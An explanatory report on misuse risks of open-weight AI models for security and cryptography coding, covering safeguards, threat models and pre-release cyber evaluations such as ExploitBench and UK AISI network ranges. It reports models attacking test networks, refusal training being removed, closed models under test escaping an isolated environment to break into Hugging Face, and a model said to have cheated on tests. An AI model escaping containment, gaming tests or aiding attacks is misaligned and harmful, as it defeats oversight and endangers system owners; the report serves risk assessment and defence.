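# Open-weight AI models for cybersecurity and cryptography coding: misuse risks, safeguards and their costs

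## Open weights and dual use in security and cryptography code

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. Some open-weight models are good at security and cryptography code. They can find and repair flaws in programs and write software that encrypts data. Both people who defend computer systems and people who attack them want these skills. Before publishing such a model, a developer needs to work out what it will still control afterwards.

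The developer of an open-weight model has very little control over its misuse, and almost all of that control comes from decisions the developer made before release. This is because people download the weights themselves and can run them on their own hardware.

### What the file contains

A large language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of small processing units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes training as a long series of corrections in which an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the model's mistakes. The result is an enormous table of numbers. No entry in it stands for "password" or "memory error", so a developer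 cannot look up the entries that hold dangerous knowledge and delete them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a model on a vast collection of text and code, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then refines the base model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human judgement, but for code it can often come from automated tests. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is also part of the second stage. It changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of that knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their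 core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it later is difficult.

Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ greatly in cost. Pretraining a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning needs far less, and anyone with the weights can do it, except that the very largest models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.) But one capable team can alter a model and share it with people who could not have done so themselves.

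### What the developer gives up

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most developers that publish weights don't publish the training data or training code. Access can also fall between open and closed, as when a company lets customers send requests to its model from their own software, or even fine-tune it, without releasing the weights. The same company can publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. NTIA, a US government agency, noted in 2024 that Google and Microsoft had released some models with open weights, though developers did not always release their most advanced models this way.

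Every request to a closed model passes through servers run by the developer or its partners, so the developer can ask who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It loses this oversight once the weights are public. It can still monitor modified versions posted on public hosting sites and try to build a recognisable fingerprint into the weights so that investigators can trace copies, but Tse and colleagues concede that such techniques do not fully replace the lost oversight. They also warn against idealising closed models, because providers see little of what customers finally do with the output, and users have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed models offer.

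The operator of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Most companies that built a product on the old version have some reason to switch, but someone who prefers that version because of its fault has no reason to.

The sharpest difference between open and closed models is that a developer can recall only a closed one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have rolled back in this way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks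 of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a more drastic case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could have carried out a comparable order for a model that people had already downloaded. Hosting sites can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find another copy. A developer that starts with a closed model can always release its weights later.

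### What open weights offer in return

Developers accept this loss of control because publication has real benefits, and several of them matter more in security than elsewhere.

Private hosting is the clearest benefit of open weights. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send anything to an outside company, so a security team can keep its source code, its logs and, most sensitive of all, its list of unrepaired flaws in-house. Tse and colleagues include vulnerability research and incident response among the uses they have in mind, and add that defenders who can run their own model depend less on a handful of providers. The June 2026 shutdown lends that argument some support, because any team that had built its work around one of the two Anthropic models lost access to that model overnight.

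Open weights also let users adapt a model to needs that a large provider might neglect. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. A utility company whose control software uses an obscure programming language can likewise train a published model on its own code, for far less than it would cost to build one.

Open weights also benefit researchers, who need them for some work on how models function internally, and they let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in January 2025 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its day. Publishing weights without the training data provides only limited transparency, because nobody can repeat the training. Still, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI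 Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, credits open weights with greater transparency, wider testing by people who try to make models misbehave, and a less concentrated market.

Private hosting protects intruders as effectively as it protects legitimate users such as hospitals. Bengio and colleagues observe that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, beyond anyone's oversight. Legitimate organisations that host their own models also take on duties that a provider would otherwise perform. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports on guidance that urges organisations to verify a model's origin before testing it and to add their own safety controls.

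### One memory error and two people who read about it

A skill or tool is dual-use when it can serve both protection and harm. In security code, these uses overlap because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

Suppose a program displays photographs. It reserves memory for a caption of 64 characters and copies the caption from the picture file without checking its length. A longer caption overwrites the memory after the reserved space. A model reviews the program, reports the faulty line and the missing check, and supplies a sample picture that makes the program crash.

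The maintainer first confirms that the error is real. This is easy for memory errors, because testing tools can detect when a program uses memory outside its reserved space. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason they concentrated on memory errors when testing the model for Anthropic. The maintainer then looks for the underlying cause, since other parts of the program may copy captions in the same careless way. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the common mistake of blocking one route to the flaw and leaving the others open. After the repair, the maintainer tries the sample picture again, and perhaps a full exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. If the exploit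 now fails, that is useful evidence, but not proof, that the program is safe.

An intruder who obtains the same report also confirms the error and traces its cause. The maintainer then adds a length check, while the intruder tries to find out who still runs the faulty version and whether the overwritten memory can do more than crash the program. Going beyond a crash usually requires close control over how the program arranges its data. The intruder still has an opportunity for a time after the repair is published, because many users install updates late and the repair shows where the flaw was.

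For a time, a model may be good at finding and fixing security flaws without being good at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later its Mythos Preview was strong at both, though the company had not trained it specifically for either. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both repair and attack. This is a company's account of its own closed models, but the explanation does not depend on whether the weights are open or closed. Developers who set out to make a model better at programming should expect it to become better at attacks too.

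Defensive uses are very valuable. The Next Web reports that Google, with AI assistance, found more flaws in its Chrome browser in June 2026 than in the previous 23 updates combined, including one that had gone unnoticed for 13 years. Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is still in dispute.

### Why encryption is a separate case

With cryptography, the code that does the harm may have nothing wrong with it.

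Standard encryption methods are public, and their strength depends on a secret key. Failures often come from the code around the method. A programmer who implements encryption has to generate keys that nobody can guess, avoid reusing values that must be new for each message, and ensure that the program's running time reveals nothing about the key. An auditor checks the same points and judges how serious a mistake is by working out what an outsider could learn from it. Someone who breaks a weak scheme uses the same reasoning to recover the message or the key. All three need much of the same knowledge, but finding a mathematical weakness in the scheme itself takes skills that most implementers never need.

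Breaking cryptographic schemes is also ordinary defensive work. Cryptographers trust a scheme largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and when someone publishes a break, users know to move to a stronger one. Fixing a broken scheme is slower and more complicated than fixing the caption error. Every program that relies on the scheme has to change, and no update can protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

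Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, and it works best when the encryption is sound. A backup program does nearly the same thing when it goes through a set of files, encrypts them and stores a key. The two differ in who owns the files, who holds the key and whether the owner agreed, none of which can be seen in the encryption routine. A developer that made its model worse at encryption would therefore hurt people who write messaging and banking software, while extortionists could still use free, well-tested encryption libraries. Making the model worse at breaking ciphers would not affect extortion, which doesn't require breaking them.

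### Three places for a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or limit harmful use. It can be applied to the training data, the behaviour that the developer trains into the model, or the service around the model. The service is easy to overlook because most people use models only through one. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and processing of inputs and outputs.

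| Place | Example for security code | Who controls it after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out collections of working exploits | The developer's choice stands, but the downloader can add material |
| Trained behaviour | The model declines to write an exploit for a named target | The downloader, through further training |
| Service around the model | Filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account closures | The downloader entirely |

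Developers of closed models use all three together because each one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. A developer that publishes weights loses the outermost layer on release. It can supply filters with the model, but anyone who downloads it can leave them off. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks supplying filters is worthwhile because they prevent accidents, stop unskilled wrongdoers and give honest companies something to build into their products.

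Trained behaviour is stored in the weights, so it reaches anyone who downloads the model, but researchers have repeatedly undone it with modest amounts of further training. The choice of training data has a longer-lasting effect, because a downloader cannot restore a skill that the model never learned. The downloader can still teach the model that skill or include the missing information in a prompt.

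Data filtering is therefore the most attractive of the three for an open-weight developer, but dual use also causes the most trouble there. Text that explains why an unchecked caption is dangerous helps both the maintainer and the intruder. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when defensive security is so closely tied to it.

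## The models on offer and how they could be misused

Some open-weight models with security skills are existing models that developers have trained further on security material and offer to security teams. Others are large general models that have security skills because they are good at programming. The large general models probably offer an attacker more, although the specialised ones seem the more obvious danger.

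### Specialised security models

Foundation AI, a research group at the networking equipment maker Cisco, publishes security models. Its first was Foundation-Sec-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, or weights. Cisco released it under a permissive licence and recommended it to organisations that want to keep their data in-house, including on machines with no outside connection.

In January 2026 the group added a version that works through a problem before answering. Its documentation page, fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, recommends the model for sorting security alerts, checking configurations and simulating attacks. One suggested task is writing attack plans for a red team, a group that an organisation asks to attack it as a test. Cisco lists attack plans against specific organisations among the uses it considers out of scope. But a red team's plan usually targets a specific organisation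 too, and differs only in that the target has agreed to it. Cisco acknowledges that the model cannot verify who its users are or what they intend.

Cisco's newer Antares models do one narrow job, which is to search a program's source code and list the files most likely to contain a given type of flaw. Cisco published two sizes, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and notes that both are small enough to run locally.

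The security company Trend Micro has two model families. *Primus* includes a version of Meta's general model Llama 3.1 8B that the company trained further on roughly 2.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) about security, mostly from a public collection of web pages. In March 2025 the company announced a related model, Trend Cybertron, and planned a version with 70 billion parameters (Trend Micro, 2025).

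| Model | Maker | Parameters | Advertised use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Cisco | 8 billion | Assistant for security staff | Terms in a separate notice |
| Antares-350M | Cisco | 350 million | Locating flawed files | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
| Primus | Trend Micro | 8 billion | Base for security tools | MIT, a permissive licence, plus Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 |
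| Trend Cybertron | Trend Micro | 8 billion | Automated security work | Trend Micro's own, with limits on use alongside competing products |

Licences can differ between models, even within one company, and a model built on another company's weights can inherit that company's terms. Users of Trend Micro's *Primus*, for example, have to comply with Meta's licence as well as Trend Micro's.

*RedSage* (2026) describes a similar model, an 8-billion-parameter assistant. Its developers trained it on 11.8 billion tokens of security text, including 28,600 documents chosen for quality, some about offensive techniques and security tools. They wanted security teams to be able to run it privately.

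These projects show how easily a developer can add security knowledge to another company's model. Cisco and Trend Micro both started from general models that other companies had published, and Cisco trained Antares-350M on eight specialised chips. Someone with malicious intent could do the same, so a developer that publishes a general model has to consider what others could train it to do as well as what it can already do.

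The makers of these models advertise them for general security work or for finding flaws in code, but none specifically for cryptography. Programmers who want help with encryption, and people who want to break it, will more likely use a general coding model. Developers of general models therefore cannot assume that specialists have dealt with the cryptographic risks.

Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber, a closed, specialised model, to a small number of approved customers because it feared what attackers could do with it. Cisco released its own models more widely, which is not necessarily careless, because a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer is likely to be much weaker than OpenAI's best. The word "security" in a model's name is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

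### General coding models

The best-known large open-weight models come from three Chinese companies. Z.AI makes GLM, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and DeepSeek makes the models of the same name. These models are far larger than the specialised ones. For example, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 94 times as many as Foundation-Sec-8B.

These models are known for their general ability. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Kimi K2.5 was among the best models at searching and browsing the web when Moonshot released it in January 2026, and that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Neither result measures security skill, but general gains in coding and reasoning also made Claude Mythos Preview better at cyberattacks.

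Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a small model can do well at a narrow task. In Cisco's own test of locating flawed files, the 1-billion-parameter Antares scored higher than GLM-5.2. But an attacker also has to work out whether a flaw is useful, write code that exploits it and change plans when something fails. Cisco did not design Antares for any of that, whereas a large general model can attempt the whole sequence.

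A large model is also harder to run. A hobbyist can run an 8-billion-parameter model on a good home computer, but a model of GLM's size needs expensive hardware or a rented server. This hinders individuals more than organised groups. It also means some misuse will happen through hosting companies, which can keep records and close accounts even when the original developer cannot.

### How to read a model's documentation

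Developers usually publish a model card, which describes the model and its intended uses, and sometimes a longer technical report. Both can be long and still omit the information most relevant to misuse. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know, and the answers can differ greatly between models, as two examples show.

The first is Antares-350M, which is documented in fdtn-ai's *antares-350m*. The second is Apertus 1.5, a general model from a group of Swiss public institutions led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. It is available with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team checked the model before release.

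| Question | Apertus 1.5 | Antares-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses does the developer advertise? | A general base for products and research, with support for many languages | Finding the files that contain a given type of flaw |
| Which uses does it forbid or advise against? | Those in a separate policy, which people must accept before they download the model | Malware, phishing, attack plans against specific organisations, and exploits without a legitimate research purpose |
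| Did anyone test its ability to attack? | Yes | No, only its ability to locate flaws |
| Who ran the test? | Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, and the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus | Cisco ran the test of locating flaws |
| Did anyone test a modified version? | The developers made versions that no longer refuse and gave outside testers access to them | Cisco reports no such test |

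Orange concluded that Apertus 1.5 was of limited use for attacks and significantly worse at them than other common open-weight models. It also found that the model did not follow required formats reliably enough for automated attacks. Such attacks rely on software that passes the model's output to other programs and fails if the output is not in the expected format. The Apertus team saw no reason in these findings to stop the release.

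An outside assessment is better evidence than a developer's assurance, and few of the specialised models have had one. But Xu and colleagues report the result of Orange's assessment in a single sentence. They do not list the tasks, name the comparison models or say how long the testers worked. They have a reason to withhold some of this, since detailed test criteria could help an attacker. They offer their review report on request, and it is worth requesting before judging the release.

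It is also unclear which version of the model Orange's published result covers. The testers could use versions modified so that they no longer refuse, but the result may come from the ordinary model, a modified one or both. If Orange tested only the ordinary model, some of the weakness it found could have been reluctance, which someone who downloads the model can remove. If it also tested the modified versions, the weakness is more likely to be a real lack of skill.

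A version without refusals shows what the model can already do, but it is not the worst case, because an attacker could also train the model to do more. Further training can often improve a model's ability to keep to a format, so Orange's point about automation may not hold for a version trained for the purpose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, because anyone can train the refusals away. That protection will shrink as the model improves. The team has named better use of tools as one of its next goals, and the next version will need a new assessment.

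Cisco did no refusal training on Antares-350M, on the grounds that people should not use the model as a chatbot. Antares is meant to work inside a sealed-off copy of a computer system, where it can issue up to 15 commands before it must answer. Cisco leaves safety to the surrounding system, and advises customers to cut off the model's network access, restrict who can use it and have a person review the results.

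This makes sense for customers who follow the advice, but someone who downloads the weights for another purpose can ignore it. Cisco does review each access request by hand. The likely harm is still small, because Antares-350M produces a list of files and works badly on flaws that have no recognisable pattern in the code. However, Cisco did not test whether anyone could turn this very small model into something more dangerous, and the same reasoning would be much less convincing for a larger one.

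A reported safety score may not measure how much a model could help an attacker. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning did well on HarmBench, which tests how well a model resists a collection of harmful requests, and Cisco also tested its security knowledge. Neither test measures whether an attacker could use the model to break into a network.

### Who might misuse a model, and for what

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they would try to do and how. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) considers three kinds of attacker: people with little skill, criminal groups and states. De Gregorio argues that open-weight models reduce the expertise, money and time that an attack takes. Unskilled people need expertise, while a criminal group often has enough expertise but too few people. A state may have plenty of both and mostly want to work faster.

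The table applies this to five activities. The entries are estimates, and each depends on how capable the model is.

| Activity | What a model adds for unskilled individuals | For criminal groups | For states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Possible flaws that they could not have found, mixed with false alarms that they cannot recognise | A cheaper search through widely used products | A search through more software with the same experts |
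| Writing exploits | Code that they could not write, though they may be unable to repair it when it fails | Less time between the announcement of a flaw and its use | More exploits at once, with a smaller gain in quality |
| Writing malware | A first working program, similar to what they could already buy | Quicker changes when security software starts to recognise a program | Some saved labour for programmers who already do this work |
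| Intruding into networks | Advice at points where they would otherwise give up, and more convincing phishing messages | More victims at once, and messages written for each of them | Faster operations, with no outside provider keeping records |
| Attacking weak cryptography | Help in recognising well-known mistakes | A modest gain, since stealing a password or key is often easier | Possibly the largest gain, because states have mathematicians and may hold recorded messages |

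Unskilled individuals start with the least, but they may not gain the most from these models, because they have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one and many already have an alternative. De Gregorio notes that criminals sell ready-made phishing kits and ransomware as a service. A model that helps to build a tool may add little for someone who can rent one that works. But the advantage of renting is shrinking, because newer models can run their own code, read the error message and try again, so a user needs less skill to get a working result.

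Criminal groups may gain the most. They have people who can check a model's work, and they already know how to make money from an intrusion, but their main limit is often a shortage of labour. A model that does an afternoon's work in a few minutes lets the same group attack more victims, and open weights let them avoid a provider's oversight.

States that can build strong models themselves or get them in other ways gain less from any single release. A state with an active intelligence service but no advanced AI industry stands to gain more, because a published model could replace years of development.

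These three labels are rather coarse. "Criminal group" could mean two people with a rented phishing kit or an organisation with its own programmers. Zhang proposes that, before testing a model, developers write down an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the particular field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, much as medical researchers publish their plan before a trial. Which test is useful depends on this description. A test by experts will exaggerate the danger from an amateur with a free weekend, because the experts can correct the model's mistakes, and a two-day test will understate the danger from a well-funded group with a year to spend.

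Apertus shows why a misuse assessment needs to specify the attacker's skill. For chemical and similar weapons, Xu and colleagues specify a moderately sophisticated attacker who works at home. For cyberattacks, they refer only to a malicious party that wants to plan, support and conceal its operations. Orange's finding of "limited usefulness" is therefore hard to interpret, because a model could be useless to a professional and still help a beginner, or the other way round.

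An attacker who downloads an open-weight model today can keep it for years and combine it with tools and training methods that do not exist yet. Zhang adds that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everything, and cites a poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI will favour attackers, at least for a while.

### Misuse so far

There are few publicly confirmed cases of someone using a particular open-weight model to commit a crime. Much of the evidence people cite consists of laboratory demonstrations or incidents in which the model, if any, is unknown.

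De Gregorio cites a news report that, in early 2025, sellers on criminal forums were offering a model made for attacks and run on private infrastructure. This is the closest any report comes to a confirmed case. It suggests that the sellers expected to find buyers, but it does not establish that the model worked, that a buyer harmed anyone with it, or that its makers started from a published open-weight model.

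The demonstrations are better documented. F5, a company that sells security products, credits Kimi K3 with finding 19 flaws in Redis, a widely used database program whose code many people had already examined. F5 also reports, as an allegation, that Kimi K3 found a serious flaw in the messaging service Telegram. Finding flaws in order to report them is defensive work, so these cases are not examples of misuse, but they do show that the model has a skill attackers want.

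*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, even if they clicked on nothing. This is strong evidence that an open-weight model can help produce a working exploit for a major program. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site and then profit from the files.

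One confirmed intrusion involved known models, but they were closed and nobody had set out to misuse them. F5 says OpenAI was testing the attack skills of GPT-5.6 Sol together with an unreleased model in an isolated environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. No public evidence from this case shows that a model anyone can download could do the same.

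The largest group of incidents is the hardest to interpret. In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". At the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Lambert connects the wave of disclosures with the growing abilities of AI, but does not name a model behind any of these events. A rise in disclosures does not necessarily mean more attacks, because defenders who use AI to find and repair flaws also disclose them. Lambert considers thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges a poor indicator of new harm because large ones happened long before these models existed.

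These events have sharpened a dispute about how much harm open weights will cause. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3, released more than a month before, had reached the level that caused so much alarm about Mythos, yet there was little public evidence of major new harm. Others had predicted far worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos.

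After Black October, Lambert largely kept to this position but was less comfortable with it, and conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. The original argument is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but much weaker evidence that the harm is small. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and victims may not discover an intrusion until long after it happens.

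Another reason for the lack of confirmed cases is that developers lose oversight of a model when they release its weights. Closed providers can report the abuse they find in their own records, while De Gregorio warns that investigators will find it difficult to link an attack to a particular open-weight model. Public reports will therefore tend to include more cases involving closed models, even if criminals use both kinds equally. A developer who waits for clear proof of misuse before taking precautions may wait a long time, and by then the weights will already be public.

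## Measuring a model's ability to attack before release

Clear proof of misuse may come too late, so a developer has to estimate before release how much its model could help an attacker. Testers usually give the model tasks that resemble parts of an attack and count how many it completes. They mainly use short tasks, exploit-development benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, which let testers compare models) and cyber ranges. These tests cover different parts of an attack, and a model can look harmless on one and dangerous on another.

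### From single skills to whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models over time using 70 short tasks, each testing one skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tasks, which include finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites, and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need, with 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for those with one to three years in security, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

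Short tasks take little compute to run, and there are enough of them to average out some of the chance variation in results. But whoever wrote the task has already done part of the attacker's work. The model doesn't have to choose a target, notice that a small discovery could be useful elsewhere or follow a plan for hours. The set also has only eight tasks at the top level, too few to distinguish reliably between the strongest models.

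Exploit-development benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The best known is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Several earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success, but *ExploitBench* ranks 16 outcomes. At the lowest level, the model only gets the program to run the faulty line. At higher levels, it causes a crash, then gains increasing control over the program's memory. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code. Automatic checks establish which outcomes the model has reached, so the results don't depend on the model's own claims.

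The ladder matters because, as with the photograph program, going beyond a crash is much harder than causing one. When Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in May 2026, crashes were routine. Only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on one flaw and only when run in its maker's own coding software. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

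A benchmark that tests only whether a model can crash a program can hide a large gap in models' ability to exploit flaws. On CyberGym, which mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by crashing the program, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at its launch in August 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, so on this benchmark alone GLM-5.3 appeared to have caught up. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a news report about Z.AI (also called Zhipu), also gives the model's score on ExploitBench, which was 54.4%. The best US models had already averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in July, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Different testers produced these two ExploitBench scores, so they are only roughly comparable.

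ExploitBench gives the model a short description of a flaw and the code that repaired it, so it doesn't test whether the model can find the flaw. This setup is somewhat realistic, since attackers can read published repairs too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox test that Lambert discussed. GLM-5.3 started from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and produced working exploits for six releases for about $1,000 each. ExploitBench's larger omission is everything that comes after the exploit, such as getting it to a victim and moving on to other machines.

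Testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to test a longer part of the attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers record how far the model gets.

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders deliberately left a route to the end. A stalled attempt is hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short tasks, partly for this reason and partly because it has few ranges.

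### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights. The two institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

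| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

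K3 earned its entire 32% score on ExploitBench from the lower and middle rungs, and could not take a single flaw to the top. An attacker would have needed to finish the work or find a better model. A developer that reports only the overall percentage leaves out whether the model could fully exploit any flaw, which is what a reader most needs to know.

On the range, by contrast, K3 completed one attempt in ten, though it got about halfway on average. Someone who has the weights can keep trying, so the best attempt matters at least as much as the average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

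The two institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which was the right choice for comparing skill. They found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, ordinary customers get the closed models with safeguards on, so the gap between what an attacker could obtain from K3 and from its rivals was smaller than the gap in the table.

The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 on its own machines and reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had done so. K3 had no confirmed success on a harder set of tasks that involve open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mainly because they work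 more reliably over long periods, and less because they know more about security.

That lead soon shrank. In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended ranges

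"The Last Ones" had no defences, which was its most obvious weakness, and AISI has since built ranges that have some. It used three of them to compare Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. The two performed comparably, the first time an open-weight model had matched a model of that level on these ranges (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026).

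The easiest of the three, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine has antivirus software, and the owners have disabled weaker login methods. K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On average, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

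In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password, and the machines have up-to-date software. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though it once reached step 21.

The hardest range, "Zero Energy", has no deliberate route to the end, and its builders had it checked for known weaknesses. Both models failed in all 12 of their attempts. But OpenAI's newer closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed it, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

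AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and the model refused none of the tasks. A successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot had removed attack material from the training data and run its own before-and-after test of the removal, but the model still completed these ranges.

Even these ranges have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm still has no consequences. AISI again did not test exploit development, so K3.1 Pro may still be unable, like K3, to take a browser flaw to the top of the ladder, although its general improvement makes that less likely. A company with well-maintained systems and people watching them can take some comfort from "Zero Energy", but many small companies have defences more like those of "Doing Life", or worse.

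### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are far too few to treat 3 of 10 against 2 of 10 as a win for K3.1 Pro.

Each model has some underlying success rate, the share of attempts it would complete if AISI could repeat the test thousands of times. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of it. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a success share p in n attempts, its limits are

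(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0–24% |
| 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The intervals for 2 and 3 successes mostly overlap. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, ten attempts with each would still produce different scores about four times in five. AISI would need roughly 300 attempts with each model to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 20%.

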